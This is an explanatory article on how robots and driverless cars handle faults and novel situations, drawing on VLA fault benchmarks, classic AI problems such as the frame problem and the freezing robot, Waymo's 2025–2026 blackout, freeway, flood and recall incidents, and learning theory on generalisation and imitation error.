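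In simulation with one motor dead, the robot stayed upright in 80.8% of trials, compared with 70.3% without the tilt module and 29.4% with a controller that made no provision for faults. When the fault was mild, the module could slightly reduce performance. With one hip motor at a tenth of its strength, the robot survived about as often without the module and could reach a little farther.

Zhong and colleagues then had the real robot pick up objects and put them on tables, with 20 trials for each combination of fault and table height. The faults included locked joints, although training had covered only weak and dead motors. With a locked joint and a 50 cm table, the robot stayed upright in 19 trials and placed the object in 16. With a 90 cm table, which requires an extreme upward tilt, it stayed upright in 14 and placed the object in 9. The tilt module limits this tilt to prevent falls,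 which caused some of the failed placements. The tests covered only one fault at a time.

### Robot arms in a changed set-up

The policy of a robot arm bolted to a table can also depend heavily on details of the hardware. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence for nine vision-language-action models. Other benchmarks mostly change the scene or the task. LIBERO-RIG keeps both fixed and changes one of eleven properties of the robot and its set-up, at five levels of severity. The complete test took 881,500 simulated episodes.

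Eight of the models ran on every set of tasks. With the normal set-up they succeeded in 93.2% of episodes on average. Success fell to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the most severe. The average hides large differences between the properties:

| Change at the middle level | Success |
|---|---|
| Scene camera moved 20 degrees around the workspace | 44.8% |
| Scene camera twisted by 10 degrees | 59.6% |
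| Arm's base shifted by 5 cm and turned by 10 degrees | 69.2% |
| Every movement rotated by 10 degrees (camera-to-arm calibration error) | 75.2% |
| Commands 20% too strong or too weak | 90.8% |
| 1 cm of noise in the reported hand position | 93.1% |

The rows can't be matched for severity, because degrees of camera movement and centimetres of noise have no common scale. But cameras on brackets are often knocked and refitted, and a policy that loses half its success when this happens will need a technician to realign the camera carefully.

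Cui and colleagues could test whether more varied training images help, because two of the models they tested shared the same design and one of them, OFT-Plus, had extra training on altered images. Averaged over all five levels, OFT-Plus succeeded in 78.7% of episodes with a moved scene camera, against 59.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, which lacked the extra training. The extra training gave no protection against rotated movements, which don't affect the camera image until the arm moves. OFT-Plus scored 66.3% on these and OpenVLA-OFT 67.3%. The extra training also didn't help when the camera on the robot's wrist was shifted, a change that is visible in the images but that the training had never included.

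### Two tests of the same noise

A second test by Cui and colleagues shows why it would be wrong to conclude from the last row of the table that these models tolerate noisy position sensors.

Two parts of the system use the position of the robot's hand. The policy receives it as a list of numbers along with the camera images. The controller, a conventional program that turns the policy's commands into joint movements, uses it as the starting point for each movement. The main benchmark adds noise only to the numbers given to the policy. The second test added the same noise to the controller's estimate, using OpenVLA-OFT on one set of tasks.

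| Noise in the hand position | Only the policy's input is noisy | The controller's estimate is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 mm | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 20 mm | 96.0% | 47.0% |

The policy tolerated noise in the reported hand position because it barely used that input. It could find the hand in the camera images, and its success stayed at 97.0% even when the reported position was completely corrupted. The controller has no camera, so a wrong position makes it move the hand to the wrong place. A real joint-sensor fault would affect both the policy and the controller, so the benign result in the main benchmark understates the danger.

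One model, X-VLA, did use the reported position, and its success fell from 97.6% to 77.7% at the highest noise level. The same design protected it against calibration errors. Most of the models command a change ("3 cm to the left"), but X-VLA commands a destination. Suppose a calibration error rotates every movement by an angle θ. If the arm sets off towards a destination at distance d, it ends up at a distance of

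2 × sin(θ/2) × d

from it. For 10 degrees this is 17% of d, so a 10 cm error shrinks to 1.7 cm after one correction and 0.3 cm after two. This is ordinary feedback, and it works even at 25 degrees, where each correction leaves 43%. Cui and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate when a policy commands changes instead, although X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training.

Feedback also explains the worst result at the fourth level of severity, where success fell to 15.3% because the control loop ran 5 times a second instead of 20. At the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17% of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the models have learned to command larger movements than they need. At the slower rate, the arm completes about 64% and overshoots. OpenVLA-OFT also carries out eight commands before it uses a new image, which takes 1.6 seconds at the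 slower rate. Its success fell to 10% of normal. Giving it four times as long to finish raised this to 21%, and giving it new images as often as before raised it to 80%.

### Impossible tasks and failed ones

A policy may score low on a damaged robot because the policy is bad or because the damage has made the task impossible. Cui and colleagues tested whether the tasks were still possible by using controllers that were given information about the fault. For example, when the fault rotated the arm's movements, they replayed human demonstrations with every command rotated back by the same angle. These replays succeeded about as often as on a normal arm, so the models' failures under this fault were due to the models rather than to impossible tasks.

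Inferring from a failed attempt that a task is impossible is much less safe. The team's test controller failed to show that the task was possible in 30 cases, but in 29 of them at least one of the models did it reasonably often.

In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked each of the seven joints of a simulated arm in turn. The success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 96.6% to 48.4% on average.

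Telling the robot which joint was locked did not help. Jo and colleagues tried a standard geometric method that accounts for the locked joint and moves the others to bring the hand as close as possible to the policy's target position. Average success was slightly lower, at 46.8%. Small errors remained at each step and added up, and the unusual arm positions took the robot outside the situations covered in the policy's training. In another test, the team released the locked joint partway through the task. The longer it had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task, even though the arm was working normally again.

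J-PARC is a trained module that corrects a robot arm's movements when a joint is faulty, leaving the policy itself unchanged. One part infers from recent joint movements which joint is faulty, and another adjusts the direction and distance of the hand's next movements. The training data came from pairs of runs with the same starting point, one on a healthy arm and one on an arm with a locked joint. Where the faulty run stayed within 2 cm of the healthy one, the target correction was zero. Where it strayed further, the target was the correction that would steer the hand back towards the healthy path.

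| Locked joint (0 is at the base, 6 at the wrist) | π0.5 alone | With J-PARC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| **Average** | **48.4%** | **55.2%** |

The average gain of 6.8 points includes results for joints 1 and 3, which Jo and colleagues left out of the module's training because the arm could hardly do anything with them locked. For the other joints, success rises from 66.7% to 76.2%.

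The table also limits how many tasks could have been impossible, because any task that a controller completes with the joint locked must be possible. With joint 2 locked, J-PARC succeeded in 56.1% of episodes, so at most 43.9% were impossible, yet π0.5 alone failed in 62.5%. At least 18.6 percentage points of those failures were therefore due to the policy, and a better correction might show that the true figure is higher. Joint 1 controls most of the arm's vertical movement, and no method succeeded with it locked, so many of those tasks were probably impossible.

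Jo and colleagues' second argument is that a joint stiffened by friction can still reach every position, so any drop in success must come from the policy. With friction in one joint raised 300-fold, success averaged 55.1%. But for six of the seven joints, success was within 7 points of the figure for a locked joint, which suggests that the motors could barely move the stiff joints. The tasks may have been possible only in theory. J-PARC did raise the average to 59.2% without any training on friction, so at least part of the loss was avoidable.

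In one test, the π0.5 model had to pick up a bowl and put it down with a real arm. It failed every trial when joint 4 or joint 5 was locked, but succeeded in most trials when the J-PARC module was added. J-PARC needs example runs on an undamaged arm for each task, which are easier to collect in a factory than in a hospital.

The module also cannot end an attempt early. When joint 1 is locked, the sensible response is to stop and call a technician, and the module's estimate of the faulty joint would be useful to pass on. But the module can only change the hand's next movements, so the arm keeps moving until its time runs out.

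## Why machines halt, or fail to halt, in novel situations

A machine in a novel situation may carry on when it should stop, as the robot arm with the locked joint did. It may also freeze, as people commonly imagine a machine will when it meets something its programmers left out. Machines freeze for several unrelated reasons, which are hard to tell apart from the outside.

### No rule applies

Expert systems, which researchers and companies built in the 1970s and 1980s, stored a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Many ran in a loop, comparing their rules with the facts in memory, picking a rule whose conditions all held, and carrying out its action, which usually changed the facts. The loop ended when no rule's conditions held.

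Suppose the hospital robot has three such rules for doors: drive through if the door is open, send the signal that opens it if it is closed, and wait if a person is in the doorway. If a trolley wedges the door half open and the door sensor returns "ajar", no rule covers this value, so the program has no next step and the robot stays in front of the door.

An unhandled exception can also halt a machine. For example, a program may look up the nearest item in its list of obstacles when the list is empty, so the operation has no defined result. If the programmer wrote no instructions for this case, the computer stops the program. The robot may still keep moving, because some motor controllers go on carrying out the last command they received. Engineers therefore add a watchdog, a timer that cuts power to the motors when no new command arrives in time.

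A catch-all rule, "if nothing else applies, stop and call for staff", is easy to add and handles the door, but it doesn't help when another rule matches but shouldn't. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations, too many to write a rule for each, so each rule ignores most of the conditions. The rule "if the way is clear, drive" ignores the state of the floor, so it still matches in the flooded corridor.

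*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes how MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, would have prescribed two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might well die of the disease first, and MYCIN had no rules about that. Critics called such programs brittle because they worked well within their subject and failed abruptly at its edge, and the cholera case shows that such a failure could look like a normal answer.

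### Reasoning that does not finish

A program that works out the effects of its actions must keep a model of the world up to date. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty of doing so, which became known as the frame problem. As Pfeifer explains it, any statement in the model could become false at any moment, though most don't. One shortcut is to assume that nothing changes unless the program contains a statement that it does. But if someone moves a saucer with a cup on it, and the program has no statement that the cup moves too, the model leaves the cup in mid-air.

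Pfeifer illustrates the problem with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot called R1 has to get its battery out of a room before a bomb goes off, but the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. R1 pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes with it and explodes. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, R2D1, has a program for telling relevant effects from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant effects to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

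R1 never halted but acted promptly and wrongly, while its two successors looked frozen although their processors were still computing. R2D1's method fails because the program has to derive each effect before it can label it irrelevant. If every effect has ten further effects, the sixth step alone has a million, which take 100 seconds to derive at 10,000 deductions a second. The seventh step takes nearly 17 minutes.

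This kind of halt is uncommon in working robots today, because the wheels need new commands many times a second and engineers give the planning program a deadline. When time runs out, the planner returns the best plan it has found so far. This avoids R1D1's problem but risks R1's, since the search may not yet have reached the bomb on the wagon. Pfeifer prefers robots that rely less on a stored model and look at the world instead. Looking works for the cup and saucer, but it can't reveal an effect that hasn't happened yet, such as an explosion.

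### Every path looks unsafe

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd halts because its planner finds no safe way forward. The planner finishes on time, and the halt isn't caused by a missing rule.

Suppose the hospital corridor is 2.4 metres wide, the robot 0.6 metres and a person 0.5 metres. The robot's centre then has to stay between 0.3 and 2.1 metres from the left wall, and at least 0.55 metres from the centre of anyone it passes. A visitor comes towards it, 0.6 metres from the left wall. If the visitor were certain to walk straight on, the robot could pass anywhere beyond 1.15 metres. But people wander, so let the standard deviation of the visitor's predicted position grow by 0.2 metres for every second the planner looks ahead. A cautious planner adds two standard deviations to the clearance.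 With t for the number of seconds until they meet, the robot can pass only if

0.6 + 0.55 + 2 × 0.2 × t ≤ 2.1

which holds up to about 2.4 seconds. The planner rejects every path that meets the visitor later than that. With one visitor this hardly matters, because he soon comes closer and the way opens. During visiting hours somebody is always three seconds away, and the robot never sets off.

Better prediction of people's paths isn't enough to keep a robot from halting. If two visitors walk side by side, 0.7 and 1.7 metres from the left wall, the planner would find no gap wide enough for the robot even if it predicted their paths perfectly. A nurse with a trolley would get through because the visitors would make room. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the movements of the robot and the pedestrians jointly, so that each affects the others. However, a robot that relies on people to step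 aside may run into someone who is looking at a phone.

### Stopping by design: the San Francisco blackout

Designers sometimes want a machine to stop. Companies generally program driverless cars to halt and request remote help when the software cannot determine what to do, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). A single car that waits a few seconds for an answer does little harm.

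On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, told the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The designers had programmed the cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

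In some cases, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for a reply. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood in traffic waiting.

Waymo said at a city hearing that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any moment for its entire fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet then had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail. Suppose each worker can handle one request a minute, though the real figure may be quite different. Waits would be short at 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the queue would grow by ten every minute. After 20 minutes it would hold 200 cars, and the last would wait nearly three minutes.

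A small staff can usually support a large fleet of autonomous cars because the cars need help for largely unrelated reasons. A blackout puts many cars in the same unfamiliar situation at once, and the staff may be unable to help them all promptly. Spare motors have the same weakness when one flood can short them all.

Most of the cars pulled over and parked, but CBS News cites 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections. Even if all of these were at dark signals, that is fewer than one for every hundred dark signals the fleet crossed. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of a Fast Company investigation, gives a broader count of nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand. That count is second-hand, and some of the stops may have been ordinary gridlock. But a low rate of stopping was clearly enough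 to cause trouble. San Francisco reported in a filing that the cars directly affected the fire department's response in three events, and that emergency dispatchers waited a long time when they tried to reach the company.

It is less clear how much of the trouble the queue caused. Waymo blames the queue, but CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed, cutting cars off from their base. More staff would shorten the queue but wouldn't help a car with no signal. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one.

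Koopman blamed operational management, not the cars' software, for what happened during the blackout. He seems right about the crossings, since the software could handle a dark signal and each waiting car was following its design. But a rule to wait for an answer also needs a fallback for when no answer comes, and whatever fallback existed did not work for the cars left in intersections.

Waymo halted the service and had its cars park until it could return them to their depots. Afterwards it began sending the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark signals more decisively. The change should reduce the number of questions in the next blackout, but it also removes some of the human checks.

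### Why a trained policy keeps going

A neural network usually performs the same fixed set of multiplications and additions for every input, so it can't run out of rules or get stuck in a deduction like R1D1. It converts any sensor readings into commands for the wheels. "Stop" is one of the possible outputs, but the network produces it only for inputs that resemble those for which it learned to stop during training.

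The network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is familiar. Take a very small network that chooses between "drive" and "stop" from one reading, the clear distance x ahead in metres. Suppose training has given it the score s = 2(x − 1), which it converts into a probability:

probability of "drive" = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The probability of "drive" is 50% at 1 metre, 88% at 2 metres and 99.8% at 4 metres, the longest reading in training. Then the hospital installs a glass door. The sensor's light passes through the glass and returns from a wall 10 metres away, so the score is 18 and the probability of "drive" rises above 99.99999%. This is higher than for any reading in training, although the training data included no glass doors, because the probability depends on how far the reading lies from the dividing line at 1 metre, and not on how many training examples had similar readings.

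Large networks have thousands of inputs and more complicated dividing lines between categories than small ones, but ordinary training doesn't make their confidence drop whenever an input is new. Engineers who want a check for novelty have to add it separately. Without one, a trained robot may still stop in a strange situation by luck, for instance if light reflected from a wet floor looks like an obstacle.

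Driverless cars combine trained networks with hand-written rules and planners, so if a car keeps going when it should stop, the fault may be in any of these parts. Waymo's recall reports describe what its cars did and give broad reasons, but they don't identify which networks or rules caused the errors.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of them drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the cars did not recognise the signs (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures.

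On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The report attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. With the second defect, a car might detect the cones correctly and still steer between them to avoid another hazard.

In May, Elliot Slade was a passenger in a car that drove through a construction zone. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he describes construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

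Waymo paused its freeway service that month. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of which it owned, to update their software. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and prioritising them over other freeway hazards, and it slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and give remote workers more ways to help a car that entered one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

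The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving, so the last three happened despite that restriction too. None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury.

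California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who pointed out that the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a final remedy at the end of November.

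It's unclear from the record how much the June update achieved. It may have prevented many incursions and missed a few kinds of closure, or it may have done little. A fair comparison between the seven cars in one day in May and the eleven in 40 days in the autumn would require the number of closed lanes the cars met in each period. In May, Waymo told Fox Business that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*), but that figure isn't limited to freeways.

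The order also cited a different kind of incident, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on 6 November. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that patrol cars do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back from debris or an accident. No sign or cone marks the closure. Hogan didn't know the manoeuvre either when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind. He knew in general what police are for, so he could tell that an officer swerving ahead with lights on didn't want anyone to overtake.

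Simply stopping would have been a poor response to most of these situations. A taxi stopped in a fast lane is a hazard, and one stopped among construction workers is still in their way. A driver who has strayed behind the cones should slow down and leave at the next safe opening, which takes some understanding of the layout.

### Water on the road

Real machines have faced hazards like the flooded corridor. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Unlike the hospital robot, it detected the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the software identified the flood as possibly impassable, but the car continued at reduced speed. According to the report, the defect was that the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads.

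That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could run, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions kept cars away from places likely to flood while a final remedy was still in development. Because they relied on forecasts and maps, they could only work where someone expected flooding. In May, cars still met floodwater in Atlanta, and Fox Business reports that one needed recovery and a handful of others were held up for a while.

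A storm on 18 November brought central San Francisco 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918. The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stranded in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded intersection, and remote operators took half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended the service late that morning. It suspended service again before the next storm, on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

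No published evidence shows that the cars stopped in November because changes Waymo made after April had left them too cautious about water. The April defect concerned faster roads, and the cars in November were on city streets. Some of them may have stopped because the software rejected the water ahead. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls them "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through it. Others may have stopped because water had disabled them, a hardware failure that would look the same in a video.

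### What "not programmed for this" can mean

The robot at the half-open door had not been programmed for that situation. People often give this explanation after such incidents, but it is misleading for most of Waymo's cases, because the software did contain something about dark signals, construction zones and floods. The gaps differed from case to case, and so did the repairs.

| Incident | What was missing | What Waymo changed |
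|---|---|---|
| Cars waiting at dark signals | Timely answers to the cars' questions | Information about power cuts, so that cars can cross more decisively |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Recognition of the signs | Better tracking of planned closures |
| Cones in the Bay Area in May | Recognition of the zone, or the right priority for it | Both, and a lower speed in suspected zones |
| Flooded road in April | A strong enough response to water the car had detected | Limits on where and when cars drive, as an interim measure |
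| Officer hidden from view | Memory of an earlier command | Software that responds better to manual commands |

The last row comes from a second recall that Waymo filed in November. In May a car had stopped correctly at an officer's hand signal. According to Tiền Phong, crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, and when the intersection ahead looked empty, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. To avoid the crash, the software would have had to keep obeying a command from someone its sensors could no longer detect, so more training images of police officers would not have helped. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

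A first fix may fail even when engineers know exactly which situation the machine mishandles. Late in 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars were passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, a common situation on American roads and one covered in every driver's handbook. The Straits Times reports that most of the known violations came after the company said it had installed the update, and in November 2026 the regulator was investigating whether the update had failed.

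## How far learning carries a machine beyond its training

Engineers can't write an update for every situation a machine might mishandle, so they also rely on its ability to generalise. They can use learning theory to work out when this is justified, and recent tests on robots show how well it has worked.

### What the theory guarantees

Suppose a network in the hospital robot labels each camera image "clear" or "blocked". Training picks one rule out of M candidates by its error on N labelled images. If the images are independent random draws from the same mix of situations that the robot will meet in use, then with probability at least 1 − δ

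error in use ≤ error in training + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

With a million candidate rules, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.029. A rule that gets 1% of the training images wrong will therefore get at most 3.9% wrong in use. The term grows with M because, with more rules to choose from, one is more likely to fit the training images by luck.

The formula is useless for a large network. A million 16-bit weights allow so many rules that the last term exceeds 23, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Engineers therefore hold back some images from training and test the finished network on them. M is then 1, and with 10,000 test images the last term falls to 0.012, however the network was trained.

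The guarantee covers only the average error. If one image in 10,000 shows a flooded floor, getting every one of those images wrong adds just 0.01 percentage points to a network's error rate. The guarantee also no longer holds once the mix of situations changes.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, worked out what can still be promised after such a change. Write S for the training domain and T for the domain of use. For any rule h among the candidates,

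error of h in T ≤ error of h in S + D + λ

D measures the distance between the domains. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of candidate rules, between how often the two rules disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in S and T that any single candidate rule achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Call the best joint rule h\*.

1. In T, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree.
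2. They disagree in T at most D more often than they do in S.
3. In S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the formula. With a training error of 2%, D = 0.05 and λ = 0.03, the error after the machine moves to another building could be as high as 10%.

An engineer can estimate D without knowing any correct answers, because it depends only on where rules disagree. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new domain. The range sensor gives the same readings in the flooded corridor as in the dry one, so D is zero and, without those answers, the engineer would detect no shift. But the right action has changed from "drive" to "stop", so no rule based on those readings can be right in both corridors, and λ is 1. A camera pointed at the floor would bring λ close to zero but make D large, because two rules can agree on every dry floor and disagree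 on every flooded one. With either sensor, the formula allows an error of 100%.

That is an upper limit, not a prediction. A network may well stop at the water, but this theory does not guarantee that it will.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which holds that, averaged over all possible worlds, every learning method does equally well on cases outside its training data, and no better than guessing.

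Suppose three yes-or-no conditions describe a doorway, giving eight situations, and training has shown the right action (drive or wait) in five of them. The other three situations allow 2³ = 8 combinations of right answers. Whatever the robot does in those three, it is right every time in one of the combinations, right twice in three of them, right once in another three, and wrong every time in the last. Averaged over the eight combinations, it is right in one and a half of the three situations, the same as if it had tossed a coin.

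People read too much into the theorem when they overlook that its calculation gives every combination equal weight. Twenty conditions make 1,048,576 situations and therefore 2^1,048,576 possible worlds. In nearly all of those worlds the right actions follow no pattern, so experience of one doorway doesn't help at the next. The actual world is too regular to be treated as a random draw from them. Walls stay put, and the right action is usually the same when a door is open a centimetre wider.

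Even a crude assumption about the world can greatly reduce the number of examples a robot needs. If the right action depends on at most one of the twenty conditions, only 42 worlds are possible: two in which the action never changes, and two for each condition. Six well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one, and the robot then acts correctly in all 1,048,576 situations.

The theorem rules out a method that learns well in every conceivable world, but nobody needs such a method. It also shows that generalisation always depends on some assumption, whether the designer built it into the network or it came from the choice of training data. The usual assumption is that similar readings require similar actions, which is false for the range sensor in the flooded corridor.

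### How small errors grow over a long task

Both results treat each case as separate from the last. A robot's situation, however, depends on what it did a moment ago.

A machine that learns by imitation can cause its own distribution shift. Suppose a nurse steers the hospital robot by joystick for a week, and training produces a policy that imitates the recordings. The nurse keeps to the middle of the corridor, so the recordings hold almost no examples of the robot 20 cm from a wall and pointing at it. The policy sometimes steers slightly wrong, and the robot drifts into that position. Because the policy has almost no examples of how to get out, its next error is likely to be larger.

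Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action in the situations the teacher visits, and T the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, the first wrong action leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T wrong steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

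ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the task's length. With one error per thousand steps, a 10-step task has at most 0.055 wrong steps on average, and a 100-step task has at most 5.05, about 92 times as many. If the robot recovered at once from every error, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1.

The following year, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy controls the robot, and the teacher records the right action for each situation that arises. These corrections are added to the original recordings, the policy is retrained, and the cycle repeats. The accumulated error now grows roughly in proportion to T, provided that the robot can recover from a single mistake without much further error. That condition fails if, for example, the robot falls down a staircase. The method is also laborious, since a person has to judge the situations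 the robot gets into, some of them dangerous.

Even without drift, a small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent and any failure ends the task, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Reaching 90% would take a reliability of about 99.9% per step. A robot that still makes mistakes on 1% of steps could reach that reliability by noticing and repairing nine out of ten of them.

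Measurements on robot arms are consistent with this, though long tasks can be harder for other reasons too. Xie and colleagues cite studies in which corrupted images or instructions caused small early errors that built up over long tasks. In hardware tests by Cui and colleagues, every model that ran all four sets of tasks did worst on the long tasks, by 5 to 18 percentage points at the middle level of severity.

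### Robots in homes they have never seen

One response to failures outside the training examples is to collect more varied examples. The company Physical Intelligence has tested this more thoroughly than most. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's vision-language-action model controlled two-armed robots on wheels in three real homes absent from its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and most chores took 2 to 5 minutes. The team reports consistent success, but it scored each trial by the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50%.

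Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing household work. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other types of robot, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures from the web.

To test whether more varied training data improves performance, the team trained versions of the model on home recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of distinct examples, so any difference came from the number of locations, not the amount of data. In mock homes new to all these versions, performance on four chores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on recordings from the test homes themselves, so the experiment detected no remaining loss of performance from unfamiliar rooms on those chores. In Ben-David's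 terms, more locations probably reduced D.

Models trained only on home recordings, either from the 104 locations or from the test homes, did much worse than models that also had the broader data. Even training on the test homes did not make up for the missing variety.

When the robot had to pick up a named item, training in more locations improved its success with new examples of familiar categories faster than its success with new categories. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but it clearly hurt performance on the new categories, perhaps because the web pictures were the model's only source of information about them. Black and colleagues also report that the robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills hidden behind its own arm, and that it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

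In April 2026, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates for a successor model that often exceeded 90% on tasks in the training data and mostly fell between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. In one test, the model folded T-shirts with a two-armed industrial robot in 80% of trials, although the training data contained no laundry folding by that robot. Ten expert operators who controlled the same robot remotely, and who had never folded shirts with it before, succeeded in 80.6%. The model also changed its technique for the larger robot, gripping the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of the smaller robots that supplied the folding data had often tilted the gripper to approach it.

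The same study includes a cleaner test of variety, which holds the quantity of data constant. The team trained one model without the fifth of the data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. On short tasks that were new to both, the model without the diverse data did much worse.

More training data can also make a model perform worse. For laundry folding, the team sorted its recordings by speed and quality and trained models on the best 30%, 50% or 80%, or on all of them. With ordinary training, adding the poorer recordings could worsen the results. When each recording was labelled with its speed and quality, more data kept helping, presumably because the model could learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them when asked for good ones.

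It is hard to tell how new the "new" tasks are. One of them was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the model could do only when a person talked it through the steps. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the team found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The outlet looked at the public footage and saw a robot arm open an air fryer's drawer and put a bottle inside, which is very close to the test. Ai and colleagues concede that the dataset is so large that they can't say for certain which tasks are unseen. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining known skills, which is a fair answer for a user who wants the task done. But it makes the range of 60% to 80% a poor guide to performance on tasks that don't closely resemble anything in the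 data.

The strictest published test in homes came from the robot maker Figure in September 2026. Its humanoid robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company had collected no data in any of the homes, and that the training recordings included none of the toys, towels or bedding used in the test. For each task, the robot used one fixed version of the model in all the homes. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, such as putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, without any safety intervention.

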